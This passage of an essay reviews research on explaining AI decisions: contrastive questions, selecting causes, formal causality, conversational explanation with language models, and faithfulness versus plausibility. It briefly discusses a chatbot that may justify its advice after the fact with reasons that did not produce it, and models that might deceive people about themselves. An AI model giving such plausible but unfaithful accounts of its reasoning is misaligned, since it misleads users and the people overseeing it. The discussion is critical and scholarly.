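Miller says that people request only contrastive explanations, and most of the authors he cites on the subject think that every why-question has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They distinguish a question about a plain fact (why did the program label this picture "fly"?) from three kinds of contrast:

- between properties: why did it label this picture "fly" rather than "beetle"?
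- between objects: why did it label this picture "fly" and that one "beetle"?
- between times: why does it label this picture "fly" today when it said "beetle" last week?

According to Van Bouwel and Weber, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. They ask about plain facts out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and a good answer then follows the chain of causes without gaps. An entomologist who has just bought the program might ask this kind of question to learn how it works, and an answer that cites five eyes against two would tell her very little.

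Miller reports this objection but does not weaken his claim. Philosophers were still debating whether the thing to be explained is always a contrast when Gijsbers (2018) took up the question. Experiments are unlikely to settle it, because one can always think up an alternative and say that the questioner had it in mind. Developers don't need the claim to hold for every why-question. It is enough for them that people often expected something else, and that a full list of causes then makes the one they wanted hard to find. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "Why not…?" was a common question.

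Users often just ask "Why?", which is harder for developers to answer. Developers could read every such question as "Why P rather than not-P?", but Peter Lipton argued that answering this amounts to giving all the causes of P. In Miller's table, two features are enough to separate the fly from the other animals, because five eyes rule out spiders and beetles and the missing stinger rules out bees. With a thousand species, the list could get very long.

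A program might therefore have to guess the foil. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that the relevant alternatives often depend on the context and on the interests of the person asking. People are good at picking these up from language and tone. Miller suggests that software could use eye gaze or gestures, or could assume that the user is comparing the case with a normal one. If a patient asks why a program diagnosed her with glaucoma, it could compare her with typical people who don't have it. Peter Lipton remarked that a sensible foil shares most of its history with the fact, which makes "beetle" a better guess than "octopus". None of this would be reliable for the bank's customer, who may be asking why the bank refused her rather than offering a smaller loan, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. If the bank guesses wrong, its explanation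 will be true but won't answer her question.

### One or two causes out of many

Someone who knows the foil may still have to choose which differences to cite. A fly differs from a spider in four of the table's five features, and Peter Lipton left open what to cite in such cases. Germund Hesslow, who had reached a similar theory of contrast earlier, thought the best explanation was the one that brought out the most differences. Most of the research in Miller's survey suggests that people are more selective than Hesslow's view implies.

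Explanations have to be selective, because almost everything has too many causes. Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, says he is unimpressed when students explain a late essay by beginning, "Well, you know about the Big Bang…" Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, wrote a short story about a Mr Jones who dies in a car accident on his way home, and the psychologist Denis Hilton later counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in it.

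In one version of the story, Mr Jones leaves work at his usual time but takes an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he takes his normal route but leaves a bit early. Both versions include a yellow light and a teenager on drugs driving the truck that hits him. Participants imagined that they belonged to Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to undo whichever detail was unusual in the version they had read, the route or the early departure. When Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine that they were the teenager's relatives, participants more often undid something the teenager had done.

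Kahneman and Tversky noted that people did not simply mentally undo the least probable event in the story. Later experiments support this, since people undid an unusual route less often when the driver had a good reason for taking it, such as collecting medicine for his sick wife. But undoing an event is not quite the same as offering it as an explanation. Miller treats these studies as evidence about how people search for causes, and uses other work to discuss how they choose which causes to mention.

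Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people explain events by citing abnormal conditions. People say the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, while faulty seals are unusual. The theory fits well with the Difference Condition because it amounts to using normal launches as the foil.

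People also prefer deliberate acts as explanations. If a man dies after eating poison, people cite the poison as the cause, but if they learn that somebody put it in his dinner to kill him, they cite that act instead. Hilton and colleagues tested this with stories such as one in which ice on the road causes an accident. The ice came from water someone had sprayed there deliberately, water someone had put there unintentionally, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. When two events were of the same type, it made little difference which was closer in time to the accident. Miller's slides *Explainable AI* (2021) rank causes in roughly this way, with human intent first, abnormality next and timing last.

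When people do this, they mix up causing something with being to blame for it. Samland and Waldmann told participants about a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, leaving none. Participants gave the professor's action a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's, though each took one pen. In a story with a happy ending, a doctor and an intern without permission both approve a drug, and the double dose cures the patient. There the ratings differed only slightly. Hilton suggests that people in such cases take "cause" to mean something like "morally or institutionally responsible".

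Miller suggests that even a simple predictive model could label some of its inputs as intentional and give them priority in explanations. This would be convenient for a lender, which could tell a refused applicant about the payment she chose to skip and leave out her postcode, even if the postcode counted for more. She might well find the explanation natural, because it is the kind people give each other, and conclude that the refusal was mostly her own doing.

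There is also some evidence that short explanations leave people with a worse understanding. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness, and asked them why the system had recommended each song. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the best understanding, but took more effort than some people thought worthwhile. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than correctness, but warned designers not to overwhelm people. Their participants were trying to learn how a system worked in general, so they were more like Van Bouwel and Weber's curious questioner than like someone surprised by a single decision.

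### What counts as a cause

Before a program can choose among causes, it needs a list of them. The obvious test, removing an event and seeing whether the outcome still happens, misses a cause when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and smashes it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown, and the test wouldn't count her throw as a cause.

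Miller recommends a definition that handles such cases. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation with variables and equations. In a model of a forest fire, F = 1 if there is a fire, L = 1 if lightning strikes and M = 1 if an arsonist lights a match. The equation for F gives 1 if either L or M is 1. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

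1. The event and the outcome both really happened.
2. In some contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, the outcome depends on the event. If one changes the event, the outcome disappears. If one leaves the event alone, the outcome still happens, even after restoring any of the steps between them to how they actually went.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Suzy throwing a rock and sneezing is not a cause, because the throw is enough.

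Suzy's throw passes because, in the contingency where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks if she throws and survives if she doesn't. Billy's throw fails the last part of condition 2, though it seems to pass by the same reasoning. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle depends on Billy's throw only because his rock would then hit it. His rock actually hit nothing, and if we hold that fixed, his throw no longer breaks the bottle.

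This gives a yes-or-no answer for each event. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned it into a matter of degree. They count the smallest number of changes, N, needed to reach a contingency in which the outcome depends on the event, and define

responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

Suppose 11 people vote and one candidate wins 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so by the obvious test no vote was a cause. But if five of them had voted the other way, the score would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have changed the result. So N is 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, N is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have none. When the winner gets v votes, each supporter's responsibility is 1/(v − 5), so a win by 8 to 3 gives each supporter 1/3.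 These numbers aren't shares of the credit, since the six majority voters in the close election have 1 each.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the measure with a game in which teams counted triangles in a picture and won or lost based on their combined accuracy. Players rated how responsible each member was for the result. The measure predicted these ratings better than either the obvious test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the true number. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says more cautiously that the measure captures people's judgments "at a qualitative level".

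The measure could be useful for automated decisions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of four warning signs, and an applicant has all four. Removing only one would not change the decision, so each has a responsibility of 1/4. The lender can tell from this score that if it mentions only one sign, the applicant may fix it and get refused again.

However, responsibility alone doesn't reproduce how people select explanations. If the Challenger explosion needed both the faulty seals and the oxygen, each has a responsibility of 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition that takes normality into account, because normality is known to affect what people call a cause. Another way to exclude the oxygen is to treat it as background rather than as a possible cause. Halpern and Pearl allow this, and accept that one event may cause another in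 one model but not in a closely related one. They think people should argue about which model is better. A developer who uses a formal definition therefore still has to decide what to treat as background.

The definition has also changed. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern allows only contingencies that keep other variables at their actual values. A single voter in the 11 to 0 election is then only part of a cause, which consists of any six voters together. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this version, and that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition "right".

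### When people prefer the less likely explanation

Miller's third finding covers the use of statistics in an explanation and the probability that an explanation is true. On statistics, he imagines a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. She wants to know what caused the low marks, and preferably what caused hers. This is awkward for machine learning, because models learn associations. A lender can truthfully say that its program marked an applicant down for changing jobs often, and that such people have tended to default, but it can't learn from the program why they default.

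On probability, Miller's slides describe a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Her doctor puts the chance that she has stopped exercising, which would explain the weight gain, at 80%. There is a 50% chance of mononucleosis, which would explain the fatigue, and a 50% chance of a stomach virus, which would explain the nausea. Pregnancy would explain all three, but the doctor puts it at 15%. If the separate causes are independent, the chance that she has all of them is

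0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

This makes the three-part explanation slightly more likely than pregnancy, at 20% against 15%. Miller lets his audience decide which is "best", but the research he draws on suggests that most people would choose pregnancy.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the three causes are independent. They may not be, since someone with mononucleosis is quite likely to stop exercising. Without that assumption, the chance of all three together could be anything from zero to 50%. A person who prefers pregnancy as the explanation here is making a small mistake, if any.

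The example comes from an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, who told participants about a woman called Cheryl with the same three complaints. Some groups considered a narrow explanation, such as a stomach virus, which accounts for only one complaint. Others considered pregnancy, or all three narrow causes at once. Participants preferred pregnancy to the combination, and preferred explanations that covered more of the complaints. The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence predicts both preferences, since it holds that simpler and more general explanations are better, other things being equal.

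In 2007, Tania Lombrozo pointed out that Read and Marcus-Newhall hadn't told participants how common the causes were, so people might have been choosing the likeliest explanation. If participants assumed that all the causes were about equally common, pregnancy was more likely than the three other causes together. At 10% each, for instance, three independent causes would occur together in one case in 1,000, while pregnancy would occur in one in ten.

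Lombrozo described a patient to participants whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several, and told some participants how common each disease was. In some cases the combination was more likely than the single disease. People given these figures still leaned towards the single disease, though less than people without them, and the combination had to be a good deal more likely before they chose it. When Lombrozo gave participants the probability of the combination directly, the preference for the single disease shrank again.

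People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. When Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant, participants thought it more likely that he was hungry and had money in his pocket than that he was hungry, even though the first can't be true without the second. McClure and Hilton found a similar pattern for successful actions, but their participants still chose the goal alone as the best explanation unless the other condition was unusual. So people don't judge an explanation only by how probable they think it is.

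### A standard to meet or an error to correct

Miller concludes that "likelihood is not everything". He says that simplicity, generality and coherence with what a person already believes are at least as important in judging explanations, and that a convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than a more likely one.

Lombrozo's results suggest that people prefer simple explanations for several reasons. The preference is partly reasonable, because without other information one cause is usually likelier than three. It also comes partly from trouble with arithmetic, since the preference weakens when someone else does the multiplication, and software should not be designed to reproduce that part. The rest may be a real bias, or people may want an explanation they can remember and use.

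The answer also depends on what the program is explaining. A diagnostic program's account of what is wrong with Cheryl is a guess about the world. If three illnesses together are clearly more likely than pregnancy, a doctor who prefers the pregnancy explanation will order the wrong treatment, so the program should help the doctor resist that preference. It could start by showing the joint probability, which helped Lombrozo's participants.

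As Miller points out, a program that explains its own decision doesn't have to guess the causes from the evidence, because it has access to them. If eight inputs contributed to a refusal, mentioning only the two most relevant to the applicant's question shortens the explanation without making it less likely to be true. People prefer few causes, and it is sensible to follow that preference here, as long as they can ask for the rest.

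Coherence with existing beliefs is a poor standard for judging explanations. A doctor who saw that the pneumonia model counted asthma as protective would have found this inconsistent with what she knew and rightly objected. But a loan officer who believes that people from a certain district are bad payers will find an explanation that cites the district coherent.

### Methods that give contrastive explanations

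When Miller wrote his survey, several researchers had built systems that could take a contrastive question, such as why a planning program did one thing instead of another, but most of these systems didn't answer by finding the difference between the two options. Giving separate complete explanations of the fact and the foil leaves the user to compare them. Miller made the same complaint in his 2018 paper. He also knew of no work that used people's biases to choose which causes of a program's behavior to mention.

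Researchers have since developed many contrastive methods for classifiers. Most of them look for a small, realistic change to the input that gets a different label. Language models are harder, because they produce text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, and it isn't obvious what should count as a different answer. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, let the user decide by supplying a scoring function. For a prompt x₀, their method looks for a changed prompt x that minimises

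f(x₀, x)

subject to

g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here LLM(x) is the model's reply to x, f counts the edits to the prompt, g scores how much the replies differ in the way the user cares about, and δ is the threshold for counting them as different enough. One version of g uses a second model to estimate how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one. Another estimates how much less helpful the new reply is.

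The method splits the prompt into words or short phrases, blanks some out and has another model fill the gaps. It runs each altered prompt through the language model, scores the replies, and continues from the most promising prompts until it finds a reply that differs enough or reaches its query limit. In one example, a model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When the question was only about conservatism, it gave the opposite answer. In another, a chatbot gave an informative reply when the user asked about the most important part of its job instead of the worst part.

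Luss and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 documents to summarise, using two of Meta's Llama models. Their method produced contrasting replies far more often than asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the reply would change. They left people out of the comparison, partly because of the expense, and had another language model judge the altered prompts. An earlier study had tested whether people could use contrastive explanations to predict a classifier's output. Luss and colleagues thought such a test made no sense for a language model, because people can't predict its replies in any case.

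By Miller's definitions, this is closer to a counterfactual explanation as Wachter and colleagues use the term. The user says what kind of difference matters but normally doesn't name a foil, and any reply that contradicts the first one counts. Someone who wonders why a chatbot recommended Lisbon rather than Porto would need a scoring function written for that question. Luss and colleagues also mention a method by Yin and Neubig that uses a particular foil. It highlights the input words that led the model to predict one output instead of another, but it needs access to the model's internals because it relies on gradients.

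The search also favours the fewest edits, but the smallest edit that changes a reply may not be the cause a person would find worth mentioning. A chatbot can ask the user what answer she was expecting, so nobody has to work out the foil from her eye movements.

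## Miller on explanation as conversation

Miller's fourth finding is that explanations are social. People choose what to say based on what they think the other person already believes. He takes this from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who pointed out that the verb "explain" needs three things: someone explains something to someone. A person can perceive something, remember it or work out its causes alone, but an explanation has to be given to somebody.

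Hilton divided explanation into two stages. The explainer first diagnoses why the event happened and then presents the result to the explainee, who is puzzled because of a particular gap in her knowledge. Miller calls the diagnosis causal attribution. If a program only displays the causes, the user has to do the explaining herself. Miller doubts that most lay users could do this, however well the program presents the causes.

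Whether a list of feature attributions counts as an explanation depends partly on how we use the word "explain". A statistician may learn everything she wanted to know from the list, and it would be odd to say she hadn't been given an explanation. But most loan applicants aren't statisticians, and the same list may not tell them what they want to know.

### Rules for an explainer

If explaining is a kind of conversation, Hilton argued, it should follow the rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had set these out in 1975 as four groups of maxims for cooperative speakers:

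- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

For explanations, Hilton (1991) translates them as "probably true, informative, relevant and clear".

Listeners also expect speakers to follow these maxims, and they interpret what is said accordingly. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks a guest what she thought of the food, and she replies that it was certainly healthy. The listener infers that she didn't enjoy it. Similarly, an applicant who finds her postcode in a refusal letter will probably infer that it mattered, even if the lender prints every input in every letter. Miller therefore warns designers to consider what people could infer from an explanation as well as its literal meaning. He thinks the maxims apply equally to charts and pictures.

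### What the listener already knows

How much explanation a listener needs depends on what she already knows. *Attribution in conversational context* (Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues, 1993) tested whether speakers take this into account. As Miller describes the study, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then had to explain to another person, who was really one of the researchers, why George had done it. Some believed this person already knew about George, some that he knew about the circumstances, and some that he knew about neither.

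Speakers tended to cite whatever they thought the listener didn't know, and they changed their explanation for listeners who knew different things. Slugoski and colleagues also tested whether people who closely monitor how they come across to others do this more. These people were no more likely to do it and, if anything, did it less.

The causes of the fight were the same no matter who asked, so no ranking of them by importance could have predicted what the speakers would mention. A feature attribution is such a ranking, and it is the same for everyone who asks about a decision.

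Halpern and Pearl's mathematical definition of explanation depends on which situations the listener considers possible. In their example, either lightning or an arsonist's match can start a forest fire. A ranger who knows only that the forest burned considers three situations possible: lightning alone, a match alone, or both. "Lightning struck" explains the fire to her because it rules out the match alone, and lightning is a cause in both remaining situations. If she had already seen the lightning, the statement would rule out nothing and would not count as an explanation, even though the lightning would still be a cause of the fire.

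### The cost of irrelevant facts

Giving people irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information on their judgments, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked undergraduates to predict a student's grade average from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. The researchers told them that 3.0 was typical. Participants who knew only the hours made predictions that differed from 3.0 by 0.575 points on average. Others also learned, for example, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and that his friends thought him honest. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades, but the participants who learned them made predictions that differed from 3.0 by only 0.315 points on average.

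Irrelevant facts had a stronger effect on participants who expected to discuss their impressions in an interview afterwards. Their predictions were 0.62 points away from the typical grade without the irrelevant facts, but only 0.11 points away with them. These participants were working harder to find meaning in everything. One read the student's never having dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and so predicted bad grades. A loan officer who receives forty feature scores and has to justify her decision to the customer is in a similar position.

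Miller uses Grice's maxims to explain dilution. Participants assumed that nobody would have mentioned the tennis unless it was relevant to grades. In a later study by Tetlock and others, the effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the facts were chosen at random. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless also found no dilution once they had given people reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied.

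Psychologists still dispute this explanation. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found weak support for it, if any. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to take the experimenter out of the conversation by giving people a summary of a court case with witnesses. When one witness reported that the defendant had threatened the victim, the average estimate of the chance that he was guilty rose from 59% to 66%. When another witness added that he took long strides and wore bright clothes, the average barely changed, from 63% to 61%.

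Madsen and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that dilution is not conversational. Readers could still assume that a court, or whoever wrote the summary, had included the clothes for a reason. The witness who described the clothes was also unreliable, and a second experiment suggested that the witness's reliability matters.

The answer would make a difference to designers. If Miller is right, a lender could reduce dilution by telling people that its list includes every input, whether or not it mattered. If he is wrong, the warning might not help. Leaving out the irrelevant inputs should work in either case. (These experiments measured people's judgments about other things, such as a student's grades or a defendant's guilt, so applying them to explanations of software is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.)

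### Why people give machines beliefs and goals

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and asked them to describe it. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Psychologists call this everyday way of explaining behaviour folk psychology. De Graaf and Malle argue that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the same terms.

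Bertram Malle has worked out those terms in the most detail. He says people first distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. If a woman trips on the pavement, they look for a plain cause, such as a loose stone. If she goes back into her house, they look for her reasons, meaning what she wanted and believed. For example, she wanted her key and thought she had left it inside. They may also mention the background to her reasons (she is forgetful) or what made the action possible (the back door was open).

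Miller thinks this suits programs that have explicit goals. A rescue robot's planning program chooses actions that lead to a goal, so "to deliver the first-aid kit" is a good explanation of why the robot turned left. If the program always chooses the lowest-cost route, that tendency is background to the explanation, much as a personality trait would be. Broekens and colleagues tested such explanations on people and found that naming the goal worked best when a single action would achieve it. In a longer sequence, people also valued hearing about the next step.

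Attributing intentions to a program is more misleading when the program only scores or classifies. Heider thought the mark of intention was trying another way when one fails. In an example from Tania Lombrozo, Romeo would climb a wall or knock it down to reach Juliet, while iron filings drawn towards a magnet would stop at the wall. A planning program that finds another route when a road is blocked is at least somewhat like Romeo, but a credit model is like the filings. If a lender says its model "wanted to be sure you could repay", the applicant may reasonably offer a letter from her employer, but the model has no input for letters.

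People also see intention more readily when the result is bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effects. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. If people judge software in a similar way, a refused applicant will be quick to believe that the model meant to harm her, and might forget about the managers who set the pass mark.

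Malle's work on wording is useful even for explaining programs without goals. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker also believes the key is there, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves that open. Similarly, a lender can write "because you have been in your job for four months" or "because our records show that you have been in your job for four months". The second version reminds the applicant that the records may be wrong.

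### How to tell that an explanation has worked

An explainer also has to know when to stop. The philosopher Douglas Walton divided an explanatory dialogue into opening, exploration and closing stages, and paid particular attention to the closing. Someone who says "I see" may just be being polite, or may wrongly think they understand. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that repeating the explanation back doesn't prove understanding either, because a person who understands something can answer new questions about it. Walton therefore has the explainer end with a short test. If the explainee fails, the explainer tries again, but another rule lets them stop for practical reasons so that the dialogue doesn't continue indefinitely.

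The listener may also dispute an explanation. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements in people's explanations back up a claim. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation for someone who has just felt the water, but an argument for someone who doubts that it is hot. Arioua and Croitoru turned Walton's theory into a formal system that can switch between explaining and arguing. The system records what each party has committed to and already understands, which prevents circular arguments. In a protocol that Miller later developed with Prashan Madumal and others, a listener can accept an explanation, ask for more or challenge it.

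### One refused loan, explained twice

Suppose a lender gives the average applicant 65 points and approves anyone with at least 60. A woman applies and gets 55. The lender's software can show how many points each input added or took away, compared with the average applicant. The lender also has her figures from last year, when it approved her for the same loan:

| Input | This year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
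| Existing debts | −9 | −9 |
| Time in current job | −7 | +1 |
| Repayment record | +6 | +6 |
| Income | +4 | +2 |
| New credit cards | −3 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | +2 | +2 |
| Savings | −2 | −2 |
| Time at current address | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | −1 |
| Score | 55 | 64 |

A lender that explains by feature attribution would send her the "This year" column. Every number in it is correct, and she would probably conclude that her debts were the problem, since she lost the most points for them. But the column compares her with the average applicant, which may not be the comparison she cares about.

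In a dialogue, the first step would be to ask her what she had expected. She replies that the lender approved her last year and that she earns more now. Her reply provides the foil, last year's approval, and shows that she knows about her raise. Five of the eight inputs, including her debts, haven't changed, so they can't explain the difference. The new credit card lowered her score by three points, but without it she would have had 58, which is still too low for approval. Changing jobs lowered her score by eight, and without that loss she would have had 63 and got the loan.

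She already knows that she changed jobs, but not that the lender restarts its count of her time in the job with each new employer. The program's explanation is therefore that her raise added two points, but moving reset her time in the job to zero, which took away eight points and was enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

The program then checks whether she has understood by asking her about a friend. He has been with his employer for as long as she had been with hers, has a similar offer of a better-paid job and wants the same loan. Should he apply before or after he changes jobs? If she answers "after, because he'll be earning more", she has missed the point, and the program should explain again. The lender may not like this question, because customers would learn from it to time their applications, which is the sort of gaming Lipton discussed.

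Her debts never came up in the dialogue, though they have the largest score in the table. If she asks how she could still get the loan this year, they become relevant, because clearing them would bring her up to 64 if nothing else changed.

### What a program needs for the dialogue

The program needs a model of the listener. In the example, that model includes the foil, the facts she already has and the rule she doesn't know. Miller calls for a "Theory of Mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to someone else. He says a more complete model could also include what the user believes about the program.

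An explainer also needs to remember the exchange, so that it doesn't repeat itself and can tell what "that" refers to in the listener's next question. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a tutor that gives a student the same correct explanation each of the three times she gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong. She is misreading which term to isolate first. The tutor has a record of her errors but, unlike a human teacher, doesn't use it to change its approach.

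Finally, the program needs a way to respond when an applicant rejects its answer. Suppose she replies that she never changed jobs, and that her new contract has a new starting date because another company bought her employer. Repeating the explanation more clearly wouldn't help. The program has to treat her reply as a dispute about a fact, show her where the date came from, and either correct it or pass the case to someone who can. With the right date she has 63 points, and the lender should approve the loan.

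Researchers had built programs with some of these abilities decades earlier. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, from the early 1990s, kept a record of what users knew and how expert they seemed, and updated it when they answered its questions or asked for clarification. Users could also interrupt it. Moore and Paris's system recorded the effect each statement was meant to have on the listener, so that it could recover from a misunderstanding. These programs mostly taught or advised people rather than explaining their own decisions, and Cawsey tested EDGE only informally, on a few people.

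Miller thinks newer researchers lost interest in dialogue largely because they were busy simplifying neural networks, a step older symbolic programs mostly didn't need.

### Conversational language models

Language models have made much of this easier to build. They can take a question in almost any wording, refer back to earlier parts of the conversation and rephrase an answer for a beginner. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using these abilities to help people understand the language models themselves. In what they call "agentic interpretability", a model proactively helps a person understand it over several turns, and builds a picture of what she knows and where she is confused. She in turn builds a better picture of the model. The model's picture of her may be an explicit record or just the conversation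 so far, including, for example, her remark that she knows nothing about gravitational waves.

Their test of understanding is close to Walton's. The model sets quizzes to find gaps, and researchers then check whether the person can predict how the model will treat new cases. For example, a model might teach someone that it rates flowery responses higher. If she has understood, her guesses about which new responses it will rate as good should match its actual ratings.

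Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation is likely to be less complete than a direct study of the network's internals, and that it may be unsuitable for a model that deceives people. Conversational methods are also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same objection, because two users who ask different follow-up questions may reach different interpretations, so results will be hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that others can check, and using language models in place of people during development. A simulated user may reveal that a method doesn't work at all, but researchers still need to test the method with people to show that it improves their understanding.

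Recent experiments with people have not been very encouraging. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared help from a language model with a fixed set of questions and answers. Participants helped by the language model answered 50% of questions about the model being explained correctly, against 47% for the others. They identified that model's errors 34% of the time, against 31%, and their own predictions were slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant. The results are preliminary, and the experiment, judging by its statistics, seems to have had only about 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

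*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) let people question a planning program through a language model. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer, but some went on much longer, which raised the average to 4.3 turns. The paper takes the other half as evidence that people needed more than a static explanation. That is plausible, but people also ask follow-up questions when the first answer is bad, and some of those who stopped may have given up. Walton's examination would help distinguish these cases.

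*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that engagement and efficacy matter more than explanations when people learn from a language model. But many of the explanatory features it measured, such as sentence length, reading level and the density of names, describe the wording of the model's answers. They don't measure whether an answer addressed what the person had failed to understand, which is what Hilton and Walton cared about.

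A language model can also make up an explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a design that reduces this risk. The language model interprets the user's question and chooses a suitable established explanation method, which produces the content. For the refused loan, the language model would conduct the conversation, but the points would come from the lender's scoring software.

A general chatbot that explains its own advice usually has no such separate source. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a man called David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and preferring the outdoors, so it put family-friendly parks first. The answer is relevant, brief and clear. But David can't tell whether those preferences led to the recommendation or whether the assistant used them afterwards to justify it, so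 he doesn't know whether the explanation meets Grice's maxim of quality.

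## The reply that an explanation must first be true of the model

David's travel assistant gave him an explanation he could follow and believe, but it may have had nothing to do with why the assistant chose that destination. Miller and Lipton come closest to contradicting each other over explanations like this.

Miller holds that the quality of an explanation depends partly on its aim. If the aim is to report the most likely causes of an event, a program should use simplicity, generality and fit with people's beliefs only to choose among the most likely candidates. If the aim is to build trust, he would rank those qualities "beside or even above likelihood". He says a simpler explanation that people understand and accept "may increase trust better than giving more likely explanations". Lipton cautions against embracing post-hoc explanations blindly, "especially when optimized to placate subjective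 demands", because developers may end up producing "misleading but plausible explanations". A developer who took Miller's advice about trust literally would do much of what Lipton warns against.

Miller calls truth a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for an explanation, though he accepts likely facts as well as true ones. On his view, a doctor who finds two explanations likely may offer the simpler one even if the other is slightly more likely.

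This safeguard depends on the explainer already having a good idea of the causes. With a neural network, often nobody has completed the diagnosis, which is the first of Hilton's two stages. An explainer who can't tell which explanations are likely gains little from being allowed to choose the more convincing of two likely ones.

### Convincing people and describing the model

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the computational linguists Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should define and test an explanation's faithfulness separately from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they complained that many researchers confused the two or didn't say which they were measuring.

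In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes shows how the program reached it. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A judge would probably ignore an explanation that made no sense, but she might keep someone in jail because of one that sounded sensible but was false.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings should play no part in tests of faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. Raters can even prefer the wrong explanation. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, many raters would probably prefer a map that highlighted the animal's snout to one that highlighted the snow.

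They don't accept users' better decisions as proof either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The system would even satisfy Lipton's rule for post-hoc explanations if its developer had promised only to help users spot errors.

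It is harder to say what should replace ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. If an explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, it should therefore predict what the original predicts.
- A model that makes similar decisions about similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them. Explanations of two nearly identical cases should therefore be nearly identical.
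- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest should therefore change the output.

Any of these can mislead. Two lenders might refuse exactly the same applicants, one because of postcode and the other because of income, if everyone in the poor district has a low income. If any one of four warning signs is enough for a refusal, deleting one from an applicant who has all four doesn't change the decision, so a deletion test would wrongly suggest that this sign didn't matter.

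Jacovi and Goldberg also expected every method to fail if researchers demanded perfect faithfulness. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where the two disagree. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. This makes their position easier to defend, but someone still has to decide how much unfaithfulness a judge can tolerate.

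### Saliency maps that ignored the network

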